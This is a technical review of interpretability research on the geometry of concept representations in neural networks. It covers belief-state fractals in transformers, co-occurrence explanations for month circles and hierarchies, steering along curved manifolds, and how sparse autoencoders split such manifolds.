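An A token moves any belief into a smaller triangle near the A corner, with corners at (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59). B and C do the same near their corners. The three triangles leave a hole in the middle of the large one, because after any token at least one state has a probability of 0.37 or more.

The next token shrinks this whole pattern, including the hole, into each of the three smaller triangles. Each further token repeats this, creating holes at ever finer scales. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) describes belief updating in general as an iterated function system, a set of maps applied repeatedly in random order. Such systems often produce fractals. The three-state process is simple to run, but predicting it exactly requires distinguishing infinitely many beliefs.

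### The triangle inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64 dimensions to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. It never saw the states or the beliefs. They then ran every possible input, calculated its exact belief b, and used linear regression to find the best map from the final activation a:

b ≈ Wa + c

The matrix W turns 64 numbers into three, and c is a constant shift. The mapped activations closely matched the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

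A regression on 64 dimensions might produce the desired shape by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged only gradually during training. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

These controls do not show that the network represents beliefs rather than next-token probabilities. In Mess3, the probability that A comes next is 0.114 + 0.659 × the probability of state A, and the same holds for B and C. The state probabilities and the next-token probabilities are therefore linear functions of each other, so a linear probe can't distinguish them, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*.

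A second process in the 2024 study distinguishes beliefs from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The second bit is random whatever the first was, but a good predictor must remember the first to get the third right. Many of the 36 possible beliefs give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. This is the stronger evidence that the network represents beliefs, but the match appeared only when the activations of all layers were joined, and no single layer held the full geometry.

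Good prediction also does not require a linear code. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

The experiments covered processes with three to five states and two or three tokens, and the group did not intervene on the activations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which reuses the trained Mess3 network, notes the lack of interventions and argues that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to find features that fail under intervention.

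Later studies disagree about the results of a tougher control, which compares trained networks with untrained ones. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same belief geometry in trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and simpler recurrent networks, but a poor fit in randomly initialised ones. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), probes recovered beliefs with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 on easy, medium and hard processes, but had no reliable advantage over probes on an untrained transformer. Predicting beliefs from the last four tokens alone worked as well or better. If a belief depends mainly on the last few tokens, a probe can probably recover it from any network that retains those tokens. High probe accuracy is therefore little evidence that a network learned to represent beliefs, unless probes on an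 untrained network do worse.

Beliefs do not always form a triangle. Riechers and colleagues also used sequences that no process with finitely many hidden states can generate. For one of them, the best compact description uses the mathematics of a quantum bit, and the beliefs in that description fill a disc. Trained transformers and LSTMs reproduced the disc more accurately than they reproduced the beliefs of a conventional approximation.

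### How attention approximates the update

Exact updating revises the belief one token at a time, while attention reads all earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers et al., 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer handles this difference on variants of Mess3. The attention head starts from the average belief and adds a correction for each token, computed independently of the other tokens. Each correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step back in the sequence, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states.

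In one of their variants, x is 0.15 and each state emits its own token with probability 0.6, so the factor is 0.55. An A alone shifts the belief by (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). For the sequence A, B, the sum is

(0.333, 0.333, 0.333) + 0.55 × (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) + (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133) = (0.347, 0.527, 0.127)

The exact belief is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). These sums form their own fractal, which the group found in the activations after the attention step. The MLP then stretches and compresses this fractal into the correct one.

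The theory also predicts that one attention head should not be enough when x is above ⅓. The factor is then negative, so a token's influence should change sign with every step, but attention weights cannot be negative. A one-head network did learn an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed both problems, and the two heads supplied the positive and negative corrections.

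### Several hidden processes at once

Real text depends on many hidden variables, and a joint belief about all of them needs an enormous simplex. For five independent processes with three latent dimensions each, the joint belief has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A network that tracks each process separately needs only two dimensions for each, or ten in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes, with their outputs merged into single tokens. About ten dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the activations, even though larger networks had room for all 242. The networks represented each process in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. This is the form of additivity that Engels and colleagues proposed, with two-dimensional features in place of single directions.

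When the processes were not quite independent, the networks still learned the ten-dimensional version first, at some cost in accuracy, and added dimensions later.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, ran the missing intervention for processes that react to each other's outputs. They replaced the belief about one process with a belief from another sequence and left the belief about the second process unchanged. The output moved about 98% of the way to the prediction that the new pair of beliefs implies. The method did not effectively steer some other processes they tried.

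### Beliefs in language models

Balcells and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models form such beliefs about a process first encountered in a prompt. They gave six open models 20,000-token sequences of two or three letters, generated by 40 hidden Markov models chosen partly because language models can learn to predict them. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than next-token probabilities could explain.

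They then changed the belief at the last ten tokens. Doing this in the later layers moved the output to the predictions that the new belief implies, often about as accurately as the unmodified model predicts the original sequence. Inserting a random belief did not produce the target prediction. But every belief includes the next-token prediction as one component, and Balcells and colleagues concede that this component could explain the effect.

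The evidence from natural text is much weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B and found 13 clusters whose activations on web text fitted a simplex with three or four corners. If a cluster represents a mixture of possibilities, the position in the simplex should predict the next token better than any single element does. Five clusters passed this test on at least one set of samples, and none of three random clusters did. Only one of the five also had a high steering score (0.42, against 0.36 for the best random cluster). Its corners seemed to represent grammatical person, and it passed the prediction test only near them, where a mixture matters least. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

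### Inferring a mean and a spread

To study a belief with a continuous range of values, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), such as "533, 460, 689, 432". This model reads each number from 0 to 999 as one token, so its output probabilities can be compared directly with the true curve. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities matched the curve well. A hundred draws are too few to reveal a smooth bell shape, so the model seems predisposed to that shape.

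Such a belief has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation, so the possible beliefs form a surface. The researchers traced two curves on it by averaging activations. One runs through means from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and the other through standard deviations from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The curves lie at right angles and both bend noticeably. Similar shapes appeared in other Llama models and in the OLMo and LFM families.

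If the numbers switch from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 draws, the model's belief leaves the first curve instead of moving along it. The output mean adapts quickly, while the spread widens and takes about 300 tokens to settle. An ideal observer who assumed a single fixed distribution would average all the numbers and still put the mean at 336 after 100 new draws, so the model is not doing exact Bayesian updating under that assumption. The model also adapts faster each time the switch repeats.

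### Why the probe direction turns

A probe trained to distinguish nine means between 300 and 700 was 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% at the last. Its weight vectors, one per mean, turn steadily as the mean grows, because the means lie along a curve. For example, if four means lie on a quarter of a circle, at (1, 0), (0.87, 0.5), (0.5, 0.87) and (0, 1), the step from the first to the second is (−0.13, 0.5), which is mostly upward. The step from the third to the fourth is (−0.5, 0.13), which is mostly to the left. The best direction for telling neighbours apart at one end therefore separates them only about half as well at the other.

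The researchers could estimate the probe vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400, so the vectors form a continuous family. They also report that a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 works worse the further a tested pair is from those values. This is weak evidence of curvature, because a cut-off between 300 and 350 would put 400 and 450 on the same side even if all the means lay on a straight line. The steering experiments are more informative.

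### Steering along a line and along the surface

Sarfati and colleagues tried to turn a belief with mean 300 into one with mean 500, keeping the standard deviation at 100. They first steered in a straight line, adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The output mean reached 500, but the spread became much too wide. They also steered along the surface by fitting a smooth curve through the average activations and moving the activation along it, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with weekdays. This kept the output close to the intended distribution.

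Steering with probe vectors gave a similar contrast. Adding the difference between the vectors for means of 700 and 300 distorted the output. Steering along the probe vectors, whose direction changes with the mean, preserved the output's spread, but only for means from about 300 to 500.

Normal distributions do not by themselves make the straight route fail. For a mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ideal logit of a number n is, up to a constant,

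n · μ/σ² − n² · 1/(2σ²)

The pair (μ/σ², 1/σ²) therefore fixes the belief. In units of 100, a mean of 300 with a standard deviation of 100 is (3, 1), and a mean of 700 with the same standard deviation is (7, 1). The midpoint is (5, 1), which is exactly the target, a mean of 500 with a standard deviation of 100. The widening must come from how the real model departs from this ideal, perhaps in its scores for numbers far from the mean.

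### Why two curves do not give the surface

If the mean and the spread were separate features that add up, the two measured curves would be enough to rebuild the whole surface. Writing c(μ, σ) for the average activation, Sarfati and colleagues tested the formula

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(500, 100) + [c(μ, 100) − c(500, 100)] + [c(500, σ) − c(500, 100)]

The predicted points clearly missed the measured ones. The researchers suggest that the mean and standard deviation interact, as they do in the ideal logits. For a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 50, the formula starts from (5, 1), adds (2, 0) for the higher mean and (15, 3) for the narrower spread, and arrives at (22, 4). This gives the correct standard deviation of 50, but a mean of 22/4 = 5.5, or 550, instead of 700. Shifting a bell curve by 200 changes the logits four times as much when the curve is half as wide, so a correction measured at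 one standard deviation is wrong at another.

The failed formula rules out the mean and the spread as two independent terms in the sum. The surface as a whole may still act as one feature with two parameters that adds to the model's other features in the usual way. The experiment couldn't test this because its prompts contained only lists of numbers, with no other concept to combine with the surface.

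## How word statistics produce these shapes

The belief triangles reflect the process that generates a network's input. A similar explanation of circles, curves and hierarchies in ordinary language models relies only on how often words occur near each other in text. Karkada and colleagues developed it for months, years and places in February 2026, and two of the same researchers extended it to hierarchies in May. They start from the word vectors behind the "king" and "queen" analogies, which are much simpler than a language model.

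### From word counts to vectors

A method such as word2vec gives every word one fixed vector, called a word embedding, and learns it only from which words occur near which. For each pair of words i and j, the theory uses a score:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

Here P_ij is the probability that the two words occur close together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. The score is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as that, and −2 for words that never occur together.

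Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately learns vectors whose dot products reproduce these scores. If it has too few dimensions to reproduce all of them, it keeps the strongest patterns in the table of scores. Researchers can therefore calculate the vectors from the table without training a network. Each pattern is an eigenvector, a list of values (one per word) that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the table. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. To get a word's coordinate for each pattern, we rescale the pattern to length 1, take the word's value in it, and multiply by the square root of the eigenvalue.

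### Four seasons on a circle

In English Wikipedia, the score for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March score about the same as June and August. Karkada's group calls this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves their score nearly unchanged.

The four seasons are a small example. Suppose a season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with each adjacent season and 0.2 with the opposite one. By the formula, these scores mean that the words occur together 3, 1.67 and 1.22 times as often as chance predicts.

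| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

This table has four patterns:

| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
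| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 | 0.2 |

The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average in PCA removes it. The next two patterns have equal eigenvalues. They place spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

The shape is a circle because the symmetry makes the eigenvalues equal. If writers mentioned summer with winter more often than spring with autumn, say with a score of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the pattern that separates summer from winter would have an eigenvalue of only 0.6, and the seasons would lie on an ellipse.

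The last pattern raises spring and autumn by 0.22 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. The twelve months bend in the same way, and this explains the rise and fall that Modell and colleagues saw in a three-dimensional view of Mistral's month circle.

With more points on the cycle, the patterns are waves that go round once, twice, three times and so on. Each wave comes as a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue. In Wikipedia, the scores for months fall roughly exponentially as the interval grows, and the height of the wave that goes round n times is then

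a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ is the interval, in half-years, over which the score falls to about 37% of its value. If σ is 1, the once-a-year wave is 1.9 times as high as the twice-a-year wave. The slowest wave is always the highest, so the first two principal components show a circle and the later ones show the bending.

### Curves with ends

Years do not wrap around. Take three periods, early, middle and late, with a score of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between early and late. After we subtract the average vector, two patterns remain. One is (1, 0, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.8, and the other is (1, −2, 1), with an eigenvalue of 0.4. There is no tie, and the points are

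early (0.63, 0.26), middle (0, −0.52), late (−0.63, 0.26)

The periods form a V, which becomes a smooth open curve when there are many of them. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. The waves no longer come in equal pairs, and they do not fit a whole number of times into the range. The theory gives each wave's wavelength and height, so it also predicts the looping figure made by plotting any two components against each other. Embeddings of years from Wikipedia follow these figures, with small kinks at the two world wars. The kinks appear because so many articles discuss the war years that the scores there depend on more than the interval between years.

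A sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so a linear probe can read the year from the curve. Karkada and colleagues proved that the probe's error shrinks as it uses more components. This is how a linear probe can be accurate even when the representation is curved, as it is for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The same reasoning applies to maps. If the distance between two places alone determines how often their names occur together, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. The group calculated these patterns for the 48 contiguous US states and found similar ones in word embeddings, in Google's text embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, they left out the strongest component because it mainly separated two-token state names, such as "New York", from the others.

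### How well the theory matches

The researchers built their word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They estimated the rate of decay from the scores and calculated the shapes for months and for the years from 1700 to 2020. The predictions closely resembled both the word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B's activations, although the comparison rests mostly on plots. The theory correctly predicted the relative heights of the waves but usually not their absolute size. The real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while the simple version of the theory assumes it has no negative ones.

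"May" did not fit the pattern because it is also a verb, and the group left it out when finding the principal components of the word embeddings. Gemma also misplaced "May" when given the word alone, but when the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the error faded over the layers. Statistics about pairs of words cannot explain this use of context. The proofs cover only word embeddings, and the group extends them to language models based on evidence that these models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones.

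*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) provides independent support. It describes an autoencoder trained to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. When the network compressed each list to 1,000 numbers, the months again formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to December. This overlap helps the network because a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas.

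The same paper also shows that cyclic statistics are not enough to produce a circle. When small networks were trained on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations, those with fewer than six dimensions placed the features on a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged the features in opposite pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature its own direction. The Wikipedia months also lost their circle as the autoencoder grew. An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, and once it has enough room, overlap no longer helps. Word2vec has to reproduce the scores, so it keeps the circle. The shape depends on the training objective as well as on the text.

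### Removing the months from the table

If the month circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues summarise their test as removing all such sentences. Their appendix describes a slightly different test, in which they kept the text but set the score for every pair of months to zero, as if the months occurred independently. Deleting the sentences would also have changed how often each month occurs near other words.

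The researchers calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the altered table. The months, again without May, still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the removed scores. In the idealised theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as there are words would have reproduced the zeros instead.

The group's explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often in texts about winter and "beach" more often in texts about summer, so both words carry information about the season without naming a month. Suppose each word i has a peak time t_i, and its probability in a text about time t is

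P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, how often two of them occur together depends only on the interval between their peaks. The symmetry that the theory first assumed for the months now follows for every seasonal word.

To see why the circle survives, suppose that every seasonal word is 50% more common than average at its peak and 50% less common half a year away. Two words with the same peak then occur together 12.5% more often than chance. If there are 1,200 such words, including the months, with peaks spread evenly over the year, the once-a-year pattern has an eigenvalue of about 75. The block of scores between pairs of months has a largest eigenvalue of 0.75, so setting it to zero can change an eigenvalue of the whole table by at most 0.75, which is 1% of 75. December keeps its place on the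 circle because of how often it occurs with "ski" and hundreds of other words.

The researchers also calculated embeddings from a table containing only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with all scores between months set to zero. The months still came out in order, but not when the words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by how strongly their relation to the months followed the calendar, so the test with the full vocabulary, which involved no such selection, is better evidence.

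### Distances along the curve

The co-occurrence theory predicts whole shapes. In 2025, Modell and colleagues had asked a more general question: when can distances between activations be read as distances between concept values? They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as dates and the number of days between them. They then assume that each value corresponds to one direction in activation space, that the correspondence is continuous, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on their distance d:

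similarity = g(d²)

If all the vectors have length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 − 2g(d²), where d is the distance between their concept values and g(d²) is their cosine similarity. When d is very small, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative, so the straight-line distance is about √(−2g′(0)) · d. A path along the curve consists of many such small steps, so its length is √(−2g′(0)) times the distance between the concept values. This result is the paper's Theorem 1.

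On the five-dimensional curve from the character-counting section, for example, two points separated by an angle θ have a similarity of (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5, which is close to 1 − θ² when θ is small. The slope with respect to θ² is −1, so the constant is √2, and any stretch of the curve is 1.41 times as long as the same stretch of a plain circle. At larger angles, the ringing makes straight-line distance a poor guide to how far apart two counts are, but distance along the curve remains exact.

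To measure such distances in real models, the group linked each point to its nearest neighbours and added up the short hops along the shortest route. Calendar dates in OpenAI's embedding model fitted well. Colour names in the same model formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but their distances matched the wheel only weakly. For years in GPT-2, an ordinary timeline did not fit, so the researchers introduced a logarithmic one, which fitted well. Because they chose it after seeing the first result, the fit shows that a simple distance can describe the curve but does not confirm a prediction. The method also needs a plausible distance to start from, which is hard to find for concepts such as emotions, and one false link between distant parts of the curve can ruin the estimate.

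The co-occurrence account gives a reason for the main assumption made by Modell's group, since translation symmetry makes similarity depend only on distance. But the two theories disagree on a detail. Under exponential decay, similarity drops steeply from its peak, and halving the interval between two points shortens the step between them by a factor of only 1.41. The measured length of the curve therefore keeps growing as the points get closer together, which Theorem 1 rules out. The conflict disappears if the embedding keeps only the slower waves, because the curve is then smooth. This may partly explain why the group had to project the text embeddings onto a few components before the distances matched, although they suspect instead that similarity in a model is more complex than any simple distance.

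The evidence on years is also hard to reconcile. If the scores depended only on the interval between two years, equal intervals should give equal steps along the curve, but in GPT-2 recent years are further apart than earlier ones. The two groups studied different models trained on different text, and neither looked for the cause.

### Trees from the same three numbers

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains hierarchies using distances in WordNet instead of on the calendar. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in the WordNet hierarchy, and the researchers found that the average score falls roughly exponentially with this distance.

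The scores from the seasons example can also be applied to bird, fish, flower and tree, with 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two animals or two plants, and 0.2 for an animal with a plant. Each word then has one close neighbour and two distant ones, whereas each season had two close neighbours and one distant one, and the patterns are quite different.

| Pattern (bird, fish, flower, tree) | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
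|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing | 1.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | animals from plants | 1.1 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | bird from fish | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | flower from tree | 0.5 |

The strongest informative pattern divides the words into broad groups, and weaker ones divide them more finely. The paper proves this order for any tree in which every word above the bottom level has the same number of branches, if the score is positive and falls with distance. The proof again uses a symmetry, since swapping two branches below any word leaves the table unchanged.

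Word statistics also produce right angles. In the example, bird has the coordinates (0.69, 0.52, 0.50, 0) and fish has (0.69, 0.52, −0.50, 0). Their average, a simple stand-in for "animal", is (0.69, 0.52, 0, 0). The step from this average to bird is (0, 0, 0.50, 0), which is perpendicular to the average. The right angles that the paper found in vectors derived from co-occurrence also passed Park and colleagues' split test, so shared words alone do not explain them.

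The main test measured how far the strongest patterns in real word vectors overlapped with the predicted ones. The researchers used balanced trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. For both embeddings calculated from Wikipedia and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, the overlap was well above the level after shuffling the vectors among the words. The Gemma result held with and without whitening, so it avoids the main objection to Park and colleagues' plots. However, using balanced trees favours the theory, because WordNet branches unevenly and the proof does not cover uneven trees.

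### What the statistics do not explain

The researchers conclude that the geometry of hierarchies "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it." Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that word statistics are enough to produce the geometry in simple embeddings. Showing that the statistics cause it in a language model would require changing the training text and retraining the model. Karkada and colleagues changed only the table behind their word embeddings. Fu and colleagues ran such a test for numbers. When they randomised the numbers in the training text, their transformer lost its readable code for remainders. They traced that code to two signals in ordinary text: which words occur near a number and which numbers occur near each other. But its formation also depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

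Tracing a shape to word statistics also doesn't show whether a model computes with it. Interventions show that Mistral reads the starting day from its weekday circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months in base 10, although its months lie on a circle. More recently, Todd and colleagues asked Llama the same kind of question about months with larger intervals. It answered every question correctly when the starting month's number and the interval added up to 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions with sums up to 96. They then trained a small add-on to the model's weights on questions with sums up to 24. At layer 18, only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 became sharper. If Llama calculated on the month circle, training should have sharpened the circle with period 12.

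Some shapes also arise without word statistics. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a small network learned to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between particular cities. The network still represented the cities as a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it was not fitted on with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the dimensions that hold the map reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, and removing them reduced it to 22%. The same is true of circles in networks trained on modular addition, where the task produces the shape and the network depends on it.

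The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku probably belongs with these cases. It has the same kind of ripples as the curve for years, but a running count of characters is not a word in the text, so it has no neighbouring words from which to make a table of scores.

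## What sparse autoencoders do with concepts of several dimensions

Researchers found most of the shapes described so far by choosing a concept, such as months or character counts, and plotting the activations for its values. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, but each element of their dictionary is a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues analyzed how such a dictionary can represent a curve, then measured how autoencoders do so in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the autoencoders preserve the curve but spread it over so many elements that no single element reveals it.

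### Why a circle attracts many elements

Engels and colleagues argued that an autoencoder lowers its training penalty by spreading elements around a circle, and that each extra element lowers it a little further. Four elements, pointing east, north, west and south, can rebuild every point on a circle. Each axis needs two elements because strengths cannot be negative. On a circle of the days of the week, Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), takes 0.62 of the east element and 0.78 of the north element, a total strength of 1.40. Many autoencoders have a training penalty proportional to this total, which averages 1.27 over the whole circle. With eight evenly spaced elements the average falls to 1.05, and with 24 to 1.01. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that small autoencoders could keep gaining from extra elements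 until they had divided a circle among dozens.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe activations with a model they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ f_i(m_i), summed over the few shapes i in S

Here m_i is a point on one shape (such as Tuesday on the weekday circle), f_i places that shape in the activation space, and S is the set of shapes in use for a given text. If every shape is a ray from the origin, this is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. The formula resembles the sum of subspaces that Engels and colleagues proposed, with the added assumption that the points in each subspace lie on a smooth shape. The group uses it as a working model and does not claim that networks follow it exactly.

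Each shape lies in a flat subspace whose dimension, *k*, can be larger than the shape's intrinsic dimension. A circle and a helix both have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but *k* is 2 for the circle and 3 for the helix.

An autoencoder captures a shape M at precision ε if one fixed set S* of at most *k* elements rebuilds every point on it:

‖x − Σ z_i(x) D_i‖ ≤ ε for every x on M, summed over the elements i in S*

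D_i is the direction of element *i*, and z_i(x) is its strength at the point x. A dictionary can tile a shape instead of capturing it, with elements that each respond to part of the shape. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, each point activates one element or very few, as when a dictionary has a separate element for each weekday. In dilution, several redundant elements fire at every point, and the set of active elements changes gradually along the shape.

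The group's recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture is guaranteed. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two elements in the dictionary. Suppose that some *k* elements span the shape's subspace, that the autoencoder's rebuilding error on the shape is at most λ, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Then the dictionary captures the shape with an error proportional to λ. For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so every pair of elements must be more than 70 degrees apart. The proof uses older results on sparse sums, which show that if directions are close enough to perpendicular, no other small set of them can produce the same sum as the right one.

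The proof assumes an idealised procedure for choosing strengths, which picks elements one at a time and may use negative values. Ordinary autoencoders do neither. Without negative strengths, a circle centred on the origin needs at least three elements in its plane. Among any three lines through the origin of a plane, two are at most 60 degrees apart, so μ is at least 0.5 and the condition fails. The theorem therefore shows what a good dictionary would allow, but it does not guarantee that an ordinary autoencoder captures a centred weekday circle.

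Some autoencoders rebuild an activation as a weighted average of stored points instead of a sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues proved that these autoencoders cannot separate shapes that a network adds together. Each stored point represents a whole combination, such as "Monday in June", so covering seven days and twelve months takes 84 points, compared with 19 if days and months were stored separately.

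### A test with known shapes

To see when capture happens, the group generated artificial activations from 48 shapes: six versions each of a circle, sphere, torus, Möbius strip, Swiss roll, helix, disk and line segment. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled all shapes to the same average size. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. The group trained autoencoders with 512 elements on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 elements to be active at once. To score a shape, they kept only the few elements that best spanned it and measured how much of its variance those elements reconstructed.

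The sparse autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four elements could be active at once. When fewer could be active, unrelated shapes shared elements, and when more could be, redundant elements fired at each point and diluted the representation. Even with four active elements, capture cannot have been complete, because the eight kinds of shape need 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four shapes at once takes about ten elements.

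### Shapes in Llama 3.1 8B

The group then looked for shapes in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that varied one concept, such as the age in "They are 30 years old.", and applied PCA to the last token's activations at layer 19.

| Concept | Number of prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 99 | Line |
| Temperature | 150 | Line |
| Day of the week | 420 | Circle |
| Year | 199 | Helix |
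| Colour (from hex codes) | about 900 | Paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface |

A "line" here has two ends but can be curved. On the colour surface, hue runs around the bowl and lightness varies along its axis. The prompts for a concept differed in little besides the concept itself, so PCA was almost certain to find an arrangement that followed it. The shapes may be harder to see in ordinary text, as Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays.

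To test whether the shapes affect the output, the group steered along them. For temperature, they sorted the activations into ranges and averaged them within each range. They then moved one prompt's activation through these averages in small steps while the model completed "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is". The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly and predictably. Steering through the colours had a similar effect on the colour names.

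These interventions show that positions on the shapes influence what the model writes, but they are weaker evidence that the model represents every value in between. The group steered only at layer 19, and Gupta and colleagues found that smoothness depends on the layer.

### How the autoencoders divided the shapes

Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs on the same layer, using 500 million tokens and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 elements. They analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each shape, they again started with the best few elements and gradually added more. The share of variance explained kept rising well after the number of elements exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies. They concluded that the autoencoders dilute the shapes rather than capture them.

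Each autoencoder element reconstructed a local patch of the curve, and together the patches approximated it with straight pieces. For weekdays, elements specialised in particular days. The boundaries between them depended on the autoencoder's design, since some designs divide the plane by angle and others by straight cuts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count elements have overlapping ranges and show a similar pattern.

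Most of the autoencoders had elements that responded to the last digit of the year, firing every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. An element that fires for 1973, 1983 and 1993 covers several separate stretches of the curve, so the elements do not simply tile it side by side. Such an element probably follows a wave with period 10, like the one in the number helix.

### Regrouping elements that belong together

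If a shape is spread over many elements, researchers have to work out which ones belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped elements that point in similar directions, but this can miss a shape whose elements point in very different directions. When each element covers part of a circle, some may point almost opposite ways, as Monday and Thursday do, with a cosine of −0.90. Clustering can still connect these two through the days between them. But if two perpendicular elements capture the whole circle, clustering has no elements in between to connect them through.

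Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which elements fire together and which exclude each other. They recorded only whether each element was active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The number h_i accounts for how often element *i* fires overall. The coupling J_ij is positive if two elements tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for all the other elements. Suppose the elements for "Monday" and "June" often fire together because both words appear in diaries. If a "diary" element explains this, the coupling between them is close to zero. The elements for "Monday" and "Tuesday" rarely fire on the same token, so their coupling is negative.

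| Regime | Elements in the group | How they fire | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | about *k* | together at every point | mostly positive |
| Shattering | many more than *k* | a few at a time, each on its own part | mostly negative |
| Dilution | many more than *k* | in overlapping sets | mixed |

The researchers searched for groups of strongly coupled elements, ignoring the signs of the couplings. They then checked whether a few principal components explained most of each group's activity. In the artificial data, this method recovered the original shapes even where the autoencoder had not captured them. The groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active elements.

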